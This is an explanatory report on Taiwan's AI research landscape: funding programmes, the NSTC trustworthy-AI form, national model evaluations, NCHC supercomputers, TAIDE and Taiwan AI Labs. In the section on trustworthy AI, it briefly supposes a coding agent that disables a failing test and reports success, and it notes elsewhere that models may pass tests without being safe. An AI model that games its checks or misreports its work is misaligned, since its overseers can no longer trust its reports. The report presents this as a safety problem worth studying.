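# AI research in Taiwan: institutions, supercomputers and work on trustworthy AI

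## The research institutions, their funding and the official meaning of trustworthy AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) research in Taiwan is mostly public work. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, but research on models, data and testing falls to a national academy, a supercomputing centre, a few university groups and two non-profit organisations. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a ministry-level body, funds most of the academic research. It also strongly influences how researchers talk about risk, because applicants to its main AI programme must fill in a form on "trustworthy AI".

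### Who does the research

Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, belongs to the Office of the President and draws its core budget from the state. Its AI specialists work mainly in the Research Center for Information Technology Innovation, the Institute of Information Science and the Institute of Statistical Science. The academy's *What is the “AI Cooperative”?* describes a scheme that links the three and offers their skills to colleagues in other fields who need help analysing large volumes of data. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) has released more than 6.2 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of the academy's research and popular science writing for developers to train models on.

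A different part of the academy, the Institute of European and American Studies, works on AI risk. Lawyers, philosophers and information scientists run an AI Governance Laboratory there. In *About Us*, the laboratory makes two objections to the European Union's AI Act: sorting systems by risk may do little about the unequal spread of power and responsibility around large language models, and European rules do not yet allow for differences of language and cultural context. The laboratory wants Taiwan, as a major user of traditional Chinese characters, to help write the international standards.

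The National Center for High-performance Computing (NCHC) runs the national supercomputers, the newest of which is Nano 4. It is part of the state-backed National Applied Research Laboratories and contributed to TAIDE, the NSTC's family of language models adapted to Taiwan. Among the universities, National Taiwan University (NTU) has received the most attention and gained the most new centres. National Tsing Hua University (NTHU) helps set the research agenda through its computer scientist Chuan-Kang Ting, who convenes the NSTC's 2025 call for AI research jointly with Chia-Hui Chang of National Central University.

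Taiwan AI Labs is a non-profit laboratory that builds AI software. It made one of its platforms, FedGPT, with the company Yating. 潘 (2026) reported in *雅婷智慧推全地端AI平台 「FedGPT」獲2027年台灣精品獎* that FedGPT keeps a firm's data on the firm's own machines. The Taiwan AI Academy is a non-profit school that teaches AI to working engineers and managers.

### Public money since 2017

The government set 2017 as "year zero" for Taiwan's AI industry, a phrase the Taipei Times attributed to Wu Tsung-tsong, the science minister in 2023. In 2018, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the NSTC's predecessor, set aside NT$1 billion a year (about US$34 million) for AI projects over a five-year cycle and planned four university centres. The NTU centre had one department for AI technology and another for automated healthcare, according to the Taipei Times report on its opening, and the university hoped to use its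 medical data archives there. The other three centres were to rely on NTU for technical help.

In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the NSTC opened the Taiwan AI Center of Excellence (Taiwan AICoE), which is more a coordinating office than a laboratory. Its first head, Tsai Zse-hong, told the Taipei Times that it would be Taiwan's point of contact for international AI projects and would guide planning for the local AI sector. Wu wanted it to bring together the government agencies drafting AI rules. Tsai was also putting together a team for a "Taiwanese ChatGPT".

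The clearest picture of what the state now wants to buy is the NSTC's 2025 call for proposals, 國科會's *「邁向新世代前瞻人工智慧研究專案」計畫徵求公告* (2025) (國科會 is the council's Chinese short name). It has four themes:

- Sovereign AI, meaning data, algorithms and models that Taiwan controls itself.
- Sustainable AI, meaning models and hardware that use less energy.
- Safe AI, meaning protection against espionage, sabotage and operational failure.
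- Agentic AI, meaning systems that plan, use tools and act in software or in the physical world.

A separate track is for "breakthrough" ideas outside the four themes, such as ways to improve models without making them larger.

The grants are modest. A team project combines three to five sub-projects, each capped at NT$5 million a year, so the largest team can ask for NT$25 million a year, or roughly US$0.8 million. The breakthrough track funds at most ten individual projects, each with the same cap. Funding can run for four years, from November 2025 to October 2029, but the NSTC commits to only two at first, and the legislature can cut the budget in any year. Grants of this size can pay for students, experiments and the further training of existing models, but not for a frontier model, even with the dedicated computing time that the NSTC is arranging with the NCHC. In return, teams must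 plan how to share their models, and the NSTC can require access to datasets it considers important for sovereign AI.

NTU added its own AI Center of Research Excellence in October 2025. The center's *Mission & Vision* lists four research pillars: education and AI; trustworthy and explainable AI; next-generation models and computing infrastructure; and multilingual and cross-cultural semantic understanding. NTU modeled the center on Japan's RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, Canada's Vector Institute and the Allen Institute for AI in the United States. The center's *History & Background* says it was founded because Taiwan's AI strategy has "critical gaps" in long-term foundational research and in lasting scholarly influence abroad. That is a fair reading of the record since 2017, as ministers have mostly justified the spending by its expected benefits to industry.

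### Trustworthy AI and AI safety

"Trustworthy AI" is the official Taiwanese term for AI that meets a list of principles such as transparency, privacy, fairness, security and accountability. AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including harm from systems that act against their developers' intentions. The two overlap considerably, since both involve making models reliable on unusual inputs, explaining what they have done, having humans oversee them and testing them before release.

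Trustworthy AI and AI safety overlap, but some problems fall mainly under one of them. A diagnostic model that works worse for women than for men fails the standard of trustworthy AI, but few safety researchers would focus on it. A coding agent that switches off a test it cannot pass and reports success to its operators is a central problem for AI safety. Principles about data and fairness can easily miss this behavior because it involves no attacker, leak of personal data or discrimination.

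Taiwanese bodies also use "AI safety" in a narrower sense. The NSTC's Safe AI theme covers research on resistance to attacks and unauthorised access, explainability, privacy techniques such as computing on encrypted data, and systems for measuring accuracy, fairness and reliability. Most of this is cybersecurity and quality control. The closest topic to the coding-agent problem is under a different heading, Agentic AI, where the NSTC lists the balance between autonomy and controllability as one of several technical challenges.

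*The Enactment of Taiwan AI Basic Act* (Yu, Hsieh and Liu, 2026) has much the same emphasis. It is a semi-official account, since all three authors have ties to the Taiwan AICoE and Taiwan's representative office in Singapore published it. They write that AI systems must remain "aligned with human values" through updates and retraining, but the dangers of language models they list are factual errors, leaks of private data, manipulation through prompts and poor traceability. The Ministry of Digital Affairs covers a wider range of risks in the classification it issued in July 2026. According to 中央社's *數發部公告AI風險分類框架 助各部會識別評估與應對* (2026), the classification has 20 types of risk in three classes: flaws in technical design, problems of operation and human interaction after release, and effects on society and the environment.

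The AI Basic Act has given the principles a basis in law since 14 January 2026. It names seven of them and makes the NSTC the central authority. The Act places few direct demands on research bodies. They should avoid collecting unnecessary personal data and build in security during development. Article 17 requires the government to settle who is liable for harm from high-risk AI, but exempts research and development before a system's actual application. The exemption ends when a team tests its system in a real-world environment or uses the results to provide a product or service.

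### The assessment form

國科會's *可信賴AI評估表* (2025), the "trustworthy AI assessment form", turns the principles into a questionnaire for researchers with NSTC grants. The Taiwan AICoE based the form on the OECD's recommendation on AI and the council's own research guidelines. It took most of the questions from a European Union checklist and from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

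The form follows a project through three stages. "Before modelling" is the collection and preparation of data. "During modelling" covers the choice, construction and checking of the model. "After modelling" begins when someone builds the model into a system and puts it to use. The main questions are these:

| Principle | Before modelling | During modelling | After modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Are the data sound, complete and representative of the intended use? | Does the model do what it is meant to do? | Can the team explain the results, and do users understand them? |
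| Privacy and data governance | Which data, from where, on what legal basis? Did people consent, and can they withdraw? | Does the team use only the data it needs? | Can people report a privacy breach, and will the team act on it? |
| Human autonomy | Is the aim to read or predict a person's mental state or behaviour? | Could the system manipulate people, and can they challenge its output? | The same two questions |
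| Fairness and non-discrimination | Who will use the system, and whom will it affect? Has the team studied bias? | Could the output deepen stereotypes? Has the team asked those affected? | Which stereotypes are common in this setting, and who deals with complaints? |
| Security and safety | Are any data synthetic? Does the team protect its sources and catch corrupted data? | Does the team detect and correct unexpected training results? | Who can obtain the model's weights? Could users mislead the system? Is there a plan for accidents? |
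| Sustainable development and well-being | The data question under transparency | Could the output harm democracy, human rights or the environment? | Can people with disabilities use the system? Has the team acted to prevent wider harm? |
| Accountability | Who is responsible for what, and which laws apply? | Will others be able to inspect the work? | Will others be able to inspect the system in use? |

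At the proposal stage, an applicant completes only the first part, which consists of a data sheet and 16 questions. The data sheet covers the AI's purpose and function, whether it needs data about people, and whether the team will take part in deployment. The applicant answers most of the questions with yes, no or not applicable, supports each yes with evidence, and claims a level of maturity. "Low" means the team has done nothing on the point. "Medium" usually means it has dealt with the matter at least once, and "high" that it has a standing procedure.

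A hypothetical team wants to train a model to flag possible tumours in lung scans from a single hospital. On the data sheet, it would tick the box for finding patterns that people have trouble seeing and declare that it uses data about people. The first question would be hard for the team to answer, because scans from one hospital may not represent patients elsewhere. If the team has compared its patients with the national population once, it can claim medium maturity.

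Six of the 16 questions are about privacy. The team must answer them even if it has removed patients' names, because they also cover de-identified personal data. It must give the legal basis for its access to the scans, say whether patients consented or why the law waives consent, and describe how a patient could withdraw. On human autonomy, it can answer no because it is not trying to infer what anyone is thinking. Under fairness, it names radiologists as the users and patients as the people affected, which is close to an example in the form's footnotes. For security, it states whether any scans are synthetic and how it would detect tampering with the files. Finally, it names a person responsible for each principle and lists the laws that apply.

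The harder questions come later, when the team has to show that the model finds tumours and that someone would find out if the system harmed a patient. But a team that builds only a component and takes no part in deployment may, as a rule, mark the final stage "not applicable". University researchers will often be in this position, which leaves the questions about real-world harm to whoever uses the model afterwards.

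The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC, 國科會) says the form is meant to make researchers think about ethical problems early, not to score their compliance, and that answering yes throughout does not earn a team a high mark. The wording of the questions supports this. Yes is no better than no on the question about using synthetic data, and answering yes to profiling people's behaviour is meant to start a discussion. The form can still affect funding. Reviewers judge proposals on five criteria, one of which is AI governance and safety, and each year an expert committee reviews the project's results together with the later parts of the form. The NSTC can end the grant if progress falls short.

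The weakness is that teams grade themselves. The form also shows a gap in official attention. It includes questions about whether users could deceive the system and whether the system could manipulate its users, but none about whether a model misleads its own developers. A careful team could still report such a model under the item on unexpected training results.

### The Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center

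A different body, the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center (AIEC), does the outside testing. According to Yu and colleagues, it was founded jointly by the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), the National Institute of Cyber Security and the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a large applied research organisation. One committee sets policy for the testing scheme and a technical group reviews the tests. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, said that the centre covered a broader range of risks than any of its counterparts abroad. Tang also invited Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to put their language models through a pilot, according to MODA's transcript of a meeting with the companies.

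The range that Tang had in mind is ten qualities: safety, explainability, resilience, fairness, accuracy, transparency, accountability, reliability, privacy and security. They appear in a draft guideline of March 2024, 數位發展部數位產業署's *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)* (2024), which is voluntary and recommends testing only for high-risk language-model products. The guideline describes actual tests for five of the ten:

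- **Accuracy:** does the model use Taiwanese vocabulary?
- **Reliability:** can it pick out the keywords of a short text and cope with wrongly written characters?
- **Security:** can a hostile prompt make it reveal its hidden instructions or break its rules?
- **Privacy:** does it give out identity card, telephone or credit card numbers?
- **Fairness:** does its answer change when the tester swaps one personal characteristic, such as age, religion or pregnancy, for another? The list has 16.

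These checks are simple and need few resources to run on many models. None of them tests for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour. Timmy Lin of the AIEC has since described plans to test image, audio and multimodal models and to help private firms set up testing laboratories.

The AIEC has become known for its "sovereign AI" evaluation, which ranks language models on traditional Chinese, knowledge of Taiwanese society and "Taiwan values". After a round published on 6 May 2026, the Taiwanese developer APMIC announced that its ACE-1 model had come in the top five overall and first on values (Wang, *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5*). By late July the AIEC had assessed 163 models, according to Taiwan News.

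The 2 September round of the digital ministry's sovereign AI evaluation covered 188 models. *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4* (吳, 2026), a report for the public broadcaster PTS, lists the top three as OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Claude-Fable-5 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, with a model from Yating fourth. The digital minister, Lin Yi-ching, pointed out that Yating's model has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while each of the top three has more than a trillion. APMIC and the research institute of the electronics maker Hon Hai also placed models in the top 20.

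The language and society questions come from the last five years of Taiwan's university entrance examinations. The values questions cover matters on which Taiwan's governing and opposition parties agree with each other and disagree with China. As an example, the minister said that a model should treat the press as a check on those in power, not as their mouthpiece. The questions are a reasonable test of whether a model knows Taiwan, but past examination papers are public, so a model may have been trained on the examination questions. The test also does not measure whether a model leaks personal data or obeys a malicious prompt.

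The ministry nonetheless presented the ranking at an event on "trustworthy AI action", according to its announcement, carried in *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果，攜手產官打造可信任AI生態系* (邱, 2026). That extends "trustworthy" to a model's political and cultural outlook, which is not among the seven principles of the Basic Act. The developers who spoke at the event, including Yating, APMIC and Hon Hai, concluded that Taiwanese firms need not match the international models in every general ability and can build products on local knowledge and industrial experience.

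## National supercomputers and the language models built for Taiwan

Public researchers in Taiwan can train language models at NCHC, the national supercomputing centre, which has brought five machines into service since 2018. Models for local use can be far smaller than those at the top of the digital ministry's ranking, and the newest machine, Nano 4, is large enough to train a modest one from scratch in a few days. Taiwan's best-known public models, however, were built from foreign ones, and one of them embarrassed the national academy.

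### The machines

Taiwania 2, from 2018, has 2,016 Nvidia V100 graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI training. It entered the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 20th place. The next two machines use ordinary processors, which suit simulations in physics, chemistry and weather research but are of little use for training language models. The centre returned to GPUs with Nano 5 and Nano 4.

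The specifications below come from NCHC's *Supercomputer* and NCHC's *HPC and AI*. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.

| Machine | Year | Main chips | Speed in petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwania 2 | 2018 | 2,016 Nvidia V100 GPUs | 9.0 |
| Taiwania 3 | 2020 | 1,800 Intel processors | 2.7 |
| Forerunner 1 | 2024 | 1,116 Intel processors | 3.5 |
| Nano 5 | 2025 | 296 Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs | 13.06 |
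| Nano 4, H200 part | 2026 | 1,760 Nvidia H200 GPUs | 81.55 |
| Nano 4, Blackwell part | 2026 | 144 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | 4.5 |

Some of the figures for these machines vary by source. TOP500's *National Center for High Performance Computing* lists Taiwania 3 at a measured speed of 2.3 petaflops. TOP500 lists the Blackwell part of Nano 4 at 5.16 petaflops, which placed it 299th in June 2026. The H200 part ranked 29th in November 2025, according to NCHC's *Supercomputer “晶創26” First Showcased in SC25 and Ranked 29th on the TOP500* (2025), and 33rd at the same speed in the June 2026 list compiled by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026).

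The TOP500 ranking is a poor guide to AI performance. It measures calculations on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need, while AI developers mostly train models with 16-bit numbers ("half precision") or smaller. NCHC gives theoretical half-precision peaks of 1,740 petaflops for the 1,760 H200s and 360 for the 144 Blackwell chips. Per chip, Blackwell's peak is about two and a half times as high as the H200's at half precision, but only about 60% as high at 64-bit precision. A government that sets its targets in TOP500 petaflops will therefore get closer to them by buying H200s, even though Blackwell chips are better for language models.

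The centre's director-general, Chang Chau-lyan, told the Taipei Times that the South Korean and Singaporean national centres had reservations about Nvidia's Blackwell chips and used the older H-series. Taiwan bought both H200 and Blackwell systems. Chang assigned the H200s to large simulations and mixed workloads, and the Blackwell systems to very large AI training jobs.

### Getting time on Nano 4

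NCHC opened Nano 4 on 1 June 2026 and let users try it free for the rest of the month (NCHC, 2026). Paid service began on 1 July. 中央社's *超級電腦晶創26系統Nano4正式營運 開放算力申請* (2026) gives the pricing principle as a discount for public research and a "reasonable" charge for commercial use. Universities, research institutes and companies can all apply.

Chang planned to give a third of the machine's time to academic researchers and NSTC-funded projects, a third to government and a third to industry, including start-ups. On Taiwania 2, NCHC intended half the time for industry and half for government-led and academic projects. Chang wanted a third for government so that agencies would not have to use AI models from other countries. Firms can bring their own data and try out a model in a confidential environment. Chang expected users to build language models for finance, law and defence.

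A third of the H200s is about 590 chips, twice as many GPUs as Nano 5 has. This is an improvement for university groups, though they have to share the chips with each other.

NCHC is also working on a way to share nodes (the separate servers that make up a supercomputer) between research jobs and its cloud service. Supercomputer users normally submit a job and wait for a scheduler to assign it some nodes, whereas cloud users expect a server to be available when they want it. Under the scheme NCHC describes, the scheduler allocates idle nodes to the cloud service, software converts them for cloud use, and they return to the research queue when cloud demand falls, so the same GPUs can be used for a long training run one week and a public chatbot the next.

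NCHC runs TAIWAN AI RAP, short for "Resilient and high-performance AI Platform", for people who do not write training code. Users can build an AI service with a visual workflow designer, call several models through one programming interface, and fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of data. The models all run on computers in Taiwan and include TAIDE, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. NCHC lists the platform's domestic data as covering traditional Chinese, Hokkien and Taiwan's indigenous languages.

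### Plan and delivery

In 2024 the NSTC announced a five-year, NT$36 billion fund for the semiconductor industry and new computing centres in southern Taiwan. The Taipei Times reported that the fund and a separate chip programme were meant to raise the government's computing power from 19 petaflops to 480 by 2028. The target date for 480 petaflops in NCHC's current roadmap is 2029.

The roadmap's intermediate targets are 116 petaflops in 2025, 196 in 2026, 291 in 2027 and 415 in 2028. NCHC's machines, including Nano 4, total about 114 petaflops, so the centre roughly reached the 2025 target in mid-2026. Reaching the 2026 target would require nearly the capacity of another Nano 4. This comparison may overstate the centre's progress, because the roadmap splits its final total between two building programmes and may not count older machines. Without those, Nano 4 and Nano 5 total 99 petaflops.

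The next machine Chang mentioned was Nano 3, a proposed replacement for Taiwania 3, which retires in 2027. Chang blamed Taiwan's late start on a limited budget. A Taipei Times editorial also pointed to scarce land, a tight power supply and much less private investment than in the United States.

Of these, electricity shows up most clearly in NCHC's own figures. The roadmap projects that the machines will draw 8.7 megawatts in 2026, 19.9 in 2028 and 23 in 2029. The centre's cloud computing site in Tainan has 15 megawatts. A 90-megawatt site at Shalun, also in Tainan, is due to open in 2029, and a delay there would probably push the 480-petaflop target back again.

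Private companies are also building supercomputers. Taiwan had eleven systems on the June 2026 TOP500 list, with a total of more than 213 petaflops, according to 中央社's *全球超級電腦榜單 台灣11套系統上榜總算力破213PF* (2026). Nano 4's H200 part supplied 38% of that. The electronics maker Foxconn has since started running a 5-megawatt cluster of Nvidia B300 chips, more than twice the power that the H200 part draws, according to 三立新聞網's *鴻海亞灣超算啟用 全台最大輝達HGX B300 AI集群營運*. Foxconn rents the cluster out on long leases, and customers had taken over 90% of it when commercial service began. Clusters like this help Taiwanese firms, but a university group on an NSTC grant would have to pay the market price.

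South Korea's new national supercomputer, Hangang, ranked 12th in November 2026 at 342.6 petaflops (翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*), three times NCHC's total and more than all eleven Taiwanese systems on the June list combined. Japan's ABCI 3.0, at 145 petaflops in June, was also faster than Nano 4, while the GPU part of Singapore's ASPIRE 2B was slower, at 66 petaflops.

Most big commercial AI clusters are not listed in the TOP500, so these rankings understate the gap with the leading AI companies. 翁 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has deployed AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. At half precision, Nano 4 is equivalent to about 2,100 H100s, or about one seven-thousandth of that total.

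### What Nano 4 could train

The calculations here are the author's own. A common rule of thumb puts the work of training a language model at six operations for each parameter and each token: two to make a prediction, and four to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 12 billion parameters, trained on one trillion tokens, therefore needs

6 × (12 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²² operations.

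Nano 4's H200s have a half-precision peak of 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. No training run reaches the peak, because chips wait for data and for each other, so the estimate assumes 40% of it, or about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Dividing the total operations in the training run by this rate gives roughly 103,000 seconds, or 29 hours.

One trillion tokens is a small amount by current standards. Google trained the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on 12 trillion. Among frontier models, the largest Llama 3.1 model (2024) took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Meta, and xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took about 5 × 10²⁶, according to an Epoch AI estimate. The leading models of late 2026 may well have needed more.

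| Training run | Operations | All the H200s | One third of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²² | 29 hours | 3.6 days |
| 12 billion parameters, 12 trillion tokens | 8.6 × 10²³ | 14 days | 6 weeks |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 years | 5 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 23 years | 68 years |

These times cover one successful run. A real project would also include failed runs, small experiments and extensive data preparation, and other users would have to wait. Even so, Taiwan now has enough computing power to train a small model of its own from scratch, though this machine could not feasibly train a frontier model.

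Getting enough text from Taiwan is harder than getting enough computing power. At the rate in the first example, Nano 4 would process Academia Sinica's 6.2 million tokens of open text in less than a second. Taiwan has 23 million people, and most of the Chinese text on the internet comes from elsewhere.

### The CKIP-Llama-2-7b case

Academia Sinica ran into that problem in October 2023, when its CKIP group released CKIP-Llama-2-7b, a free language model with seven billion parameters. The group, which has worked on the computer processing of Chinese for decades, built the model from Meta's Llama 2 and Atom-7b, a version of Llama 2 that developers in China had trained further on Chinese text.

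Users soon asked the model about Taiwan. Its answers gave National Day as 1 October, which is China's (Taiwan's is 10 October), and the national anthem as "March of the Volunteers", which is also China's. Academia Sinica withdrew the model within days. It described the work as an individual researcher's small project, meant for analysing historical figures of the Ming and Qing dynasties, and said the project had no connection with TAIDE.

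One explanation for the answers was the fine-tuning data. The group had taken sets of questions and answers from China and used a program to convert the simplified characters into the traditional ones that Taiwan uses. Such a program changes only the script, so an answer that gives 1 October as National Day still gives that date, but in characters that make it look Taiwanese. The other explanation was that the model had learned the answers from text that Meta used to train Llama 2.

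The first is more convincing because Chinese made up only 0.13% of Llama 2's training text, by Meta's count, and fine-tuning strongly and directly affects how a model answers short factual questions. But Atom-7b's extra Chinese training could have taught the model the same things before the CKIP group added anything. Testing Llama 2, Atom-7b and the finished model on the same questions would largely settle the matter.

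Either way, the problem did not require anyone to attack the model or plant anything in it. The group built the model from free material that was good enough for its purpose and published it under the national academy's name, and the public then used it as a general chatbot. Testing the model with a short list of questions about Taiwan before release would have caught the problem.

### TAIDE

The NSTC had begun TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, earlier in 2023. Its team also started from Llama 2 but chose what to add much more carefully.

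The TAIDE team first gathered Taiwanese text that it had permission to use, including news reports, court judgments and legislative records. It then added more than 24,000 Chinese characters and words to the model's vocabulary. Llama 2 had single tokens for only a small share of Chinese characters and split each of the others into as many as three tokens, which made Chinese text slow to process and took up more of the model's limited context window.

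Next, the team continued training the model to predict the next token, now using the Taiwanese text. At this stage a model picks up local names, institutions and turns of phrase. Finally, the team fine-tuned the model on examples of requests and good replies, which turned it from a text predictor into an assistant.

The NSTC released the first models to the public in April 2024 and a version built on Llama 3 within weeks. The team later moved to the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from Google, and its releases continued into February 2026.

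On a test its developers designed, the first chat model scored far above the original Llama 2 of the same size and close to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was already an old model by then. GPT-4 marked the answers, and the tasks were writing articles and letters, summarising, and translating between Chinese and English. These tasks suit a model that civil servants might use for drafting, but they do little to test knowledge of Taiwan, such as the date of its National Day.

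TAIDE's status as sovereign AI is open to doubt because its models start from Llama or Gemma, so Taiwan controls only part of what went into them. The TAIDE team can choose every document it adds, but it cannot inspect the data Meta or Google used, because neither company publishes it. Continued training can weaken what a model learned earlier but does not reliably remove it. The team also depends on the two companies to keep releasing good models on terms it can accept.

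Training from scratch would solve only part of this problem, because Taiwan does not have trillions of tokens of its own text. A Taiwanese base model would still learn mostly from foreign writing, much of it in English or simplified Chinese. But its developers could see and filter all of that writing, and trace a bad answer back to its origin. For a court or a defence ministry, this may justify using a third of Nano 4 for six weeks, but a small firm that wants a customer-service bot would probably do better with the latest Gemma.

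NCHC uses "sovereign AI" in a looser sense. Its platform includes TAIDE, Gemma and Llama as models for local deployment, so the term refers mainly to where the model runs and who holds the data. Local deployment protects confidential files and keeps a service running if a foreign company cuts off access, but it does not change what the model has already learned. The Taipei Times editorial went further and suggested processing less sensitive work, such as weather modelling and drug design, in data centres in Paraguay under a "data embassy" agreement, while keeping defence and chip design in Taiwan.

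The hardware also depends on American companies. Taiwanese factories make the chips in Nano 4, but an American company designs and sells them. NCHC also buys from AMD to avoid relying on a single supplier, but AMD is American too. The multimodal foundation model in the NSTC's 2026 plan, which would handle images or sound as well as text, would reduce the dependence on foreign models only if the council trained it from scratch.

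## Taiwan AI Labs and the Taiwan AI Academy

Taiwan AI Labs and the Taiwan AI Academy, the two non-profit organisations that work alongside the state bodies, were both founded in 2017. Taiwan AI Labs builds software and studies manipulation on social media.

### Ethan Tu's laboratory

Ethan Tu directed AI research for Microsoft in the Asia-Pacific region before returning home from the United States to found Taiwan AI Labs. In Taiwan he is better known as the creator of PTT, a text-based forum that he and fellow NTU students started in 1995 because they found the university's official bulletin board too tightly controlled. Users elect moderators and can remove them, and everyone sees the same posts.

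Accounts of the lab's funding differ. Taiwan Today's *Plans for Taiwan AI Labs unveiled* (2017) described it as privately funded, with the chip designer MediaTek among the backers. In *Andrew Visits Taiwan AI Labs*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng mentioned both government and private money, and Focus Taiwan's *'Troll groups' use missile alert debacle to influence election* (2024) called the lab "government-backed". The lab had about a hundred engineers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its commercial partners are TAIMedimg, which works with it on medical AI, and Yating, which develops FedGPT for companies. Tu recalled in a column for the financial news site Anue that the lab released a speech-transcription program, also called Yating, in its first two years.

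Tu's idea of responsible AI is mainly about inspection. He said in TaiwanPlus' *When AI Sings* that a system should be "verifiable, traceable, and auditable before you use it". He also wants civil-society groups, not government agencies, to be the main evaluators of public-private projects, according to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Ethan Tu and Billion Lee on How Taiwan's Civil Society Collaborates* (2024).

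In Taiwan FactCheck Center's *ChatGPT恐成最大假訊息製造源?*, Tu argued that training chatbots to follow ethical rules makes most answers better but makes the remaining false or biased ones harder to notice, because they have already got past the rules. AI safety researchers have a similar worry about models that learn to pass a test without becoming safe.

### Federated learning

Hospitals can seldom hand over patient records, so a team that wants to train a model on several hospitals' data has to do it without collecting the data. The lab promotes federated learning for this purpose. One round of training has four steps:

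1. A server sends every hospital the same model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records, which changes the model's parameters.
3. Each hospital sends back the new parameters and its number of records, but not the records themselves.
4. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and sends out the result for the next round.

For a single parameter and K hospitals, the new shared value is

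w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K),

where w₁ is the first hospital's value after training, n₁ is its number of records, and so on. Suppose that three hospitals have 100, 300 and 600 records and arrive at values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The server calculates

(100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.4 + 600 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.44.

A simple average would be 0.37. A real model has millions of parameters or more, and the server repeats the calculation for each of them over many rounds.

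The records stay in the hospital, but the updates can still reveal them. In a layer of the model that multiplies each item of a patient's data by a weight and adds a constant, one training step on one patient changes each weight in proportion to an error term times the matching item of data. The constant changes in proportion to the error term alone, so anyone who sees both changes can divide each weight's change by the constant's and recover the patient's data exactly. Training on many patients at once makes this harder, though attackers can sometimes reconstruct images from small batches.

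One remedy, secure aggregation, hides each hospital's update from the server. Every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the example, hospitals A and B might agree on 50, A and C on 30, and B and C on 10:

| Hospital | Records | Local value | Records × value | Number the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 20 + 50 + 30 = 100 |
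| B | 300 | 0.4 | 120 | 120 − 50 + 10 = 80 |
| C | 600 | 0.5 | 300 | 300 − 30 − 10 = 260 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 440 | 440 |

The server still gets 440 and divides by 1,000, but it cannot recover any one hospital's contribution. If A and B work together, they can subtract their own contributions and learn C's. The finished model may also have memorised details of unusual patients. Differential privacy reduces both risks by limiting how far any one record can change a hospital's update and then adding random noise, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

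The other difficulty is that hospitals differ in their patients, their scanners and the way they record a diagnosis. A value of 0.2 suited hospital A's own data, but the hospital gets back 0.44. If A is a children's hospital, the shared model may work less well there than one trained only on its 100 records. Developers can reduce the problem by averaging the local models more often, penalising those that move far from the shared one, or letting each hospital fine-tune the final model for itself. Common data standards also help. Tu said in Taiwan Frontlines' *How AI is Shaping Taiwan's Security, Society, and Strategy* that 92% of medical centres, the top tier of Taiwanese hospitals, had worked together on a common data model and protocol.

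His main medical example was a model that identifies COVID-19 on chest X-rays, which the lab trained during the pandemic on images held at separate hospitals. He did not say how many hospitals or patients were involved, and he gave no error rates. The project is therefore better evidence that hospitals could cooperate quickly than that doctors could rely on the model. If one hospital supplies most of the infected patients, a model can learn to recognise that hospital's scanner instead of the disease. Testing the model at a hospital that took no part in the training would expose this error.

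In January 2021, Tu became president of the new Taiwan AI Federated Learning Alliance, which was to bring together companies, government and universities to develop the technique for medicine, transport, manufacturing, finance and art. The lab's announcement, AI Taiwan's *"Taiwan AI Federated Learning Alliance" encourages AI advancement while protecting privacy rights*, also promised common standards, certification and policy proposals. Taiwan AI Labs says a separate alliance for hospitals followed in November.

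### Finding coordinated accounts

The lab's social media research starts with public posts and comments. Its Infodemic platform groups news and discussion into "events" and searches for accounts that behave alike. In Taiwan FactCheck Center's *#俄烏資訊戰 AI輔助辨識假訊息 PTT創世神杜奕瑾*, Tu explained that the lab studies how messages spread because he considers it dangerous to let AI decide whether a news story is true.

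He described the grouping method on National Education Radio's *新聞真假掰* (2022). On PTT, the lab looked for accounts that turned up together and were absent together, and measured the pattern with the phi coefficient. For two accounts,

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

where a is the number of discussions that both joined, b and c are the numbers that only one of them joined, and d is the number that neither joined. Suppose there are 1,000 discussions and each account joins 100. By chance they would meet in about ten, which gives a coefficient of 0. Ordinary users scored about 0.02, or 12 shared discussions in this example. The lab's suspicious accounts scored 0.35, which would mean 41 or 42.

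The lab found two groups of nearly 100 accounts each posting about the war in Ukraine. The accounts repeated the charge that Ukraine was using "emotional blackmail" when it asked the Taiwanese computer maker Asus to stop supplying Russia. One group was active from Monday to Thursday between 11 a.m. and 8 p.m., and the other on Wednesdays and Thursdays between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Some of the accounts had already appeared in the lab's 2021 analysis of posts about the pandemic.

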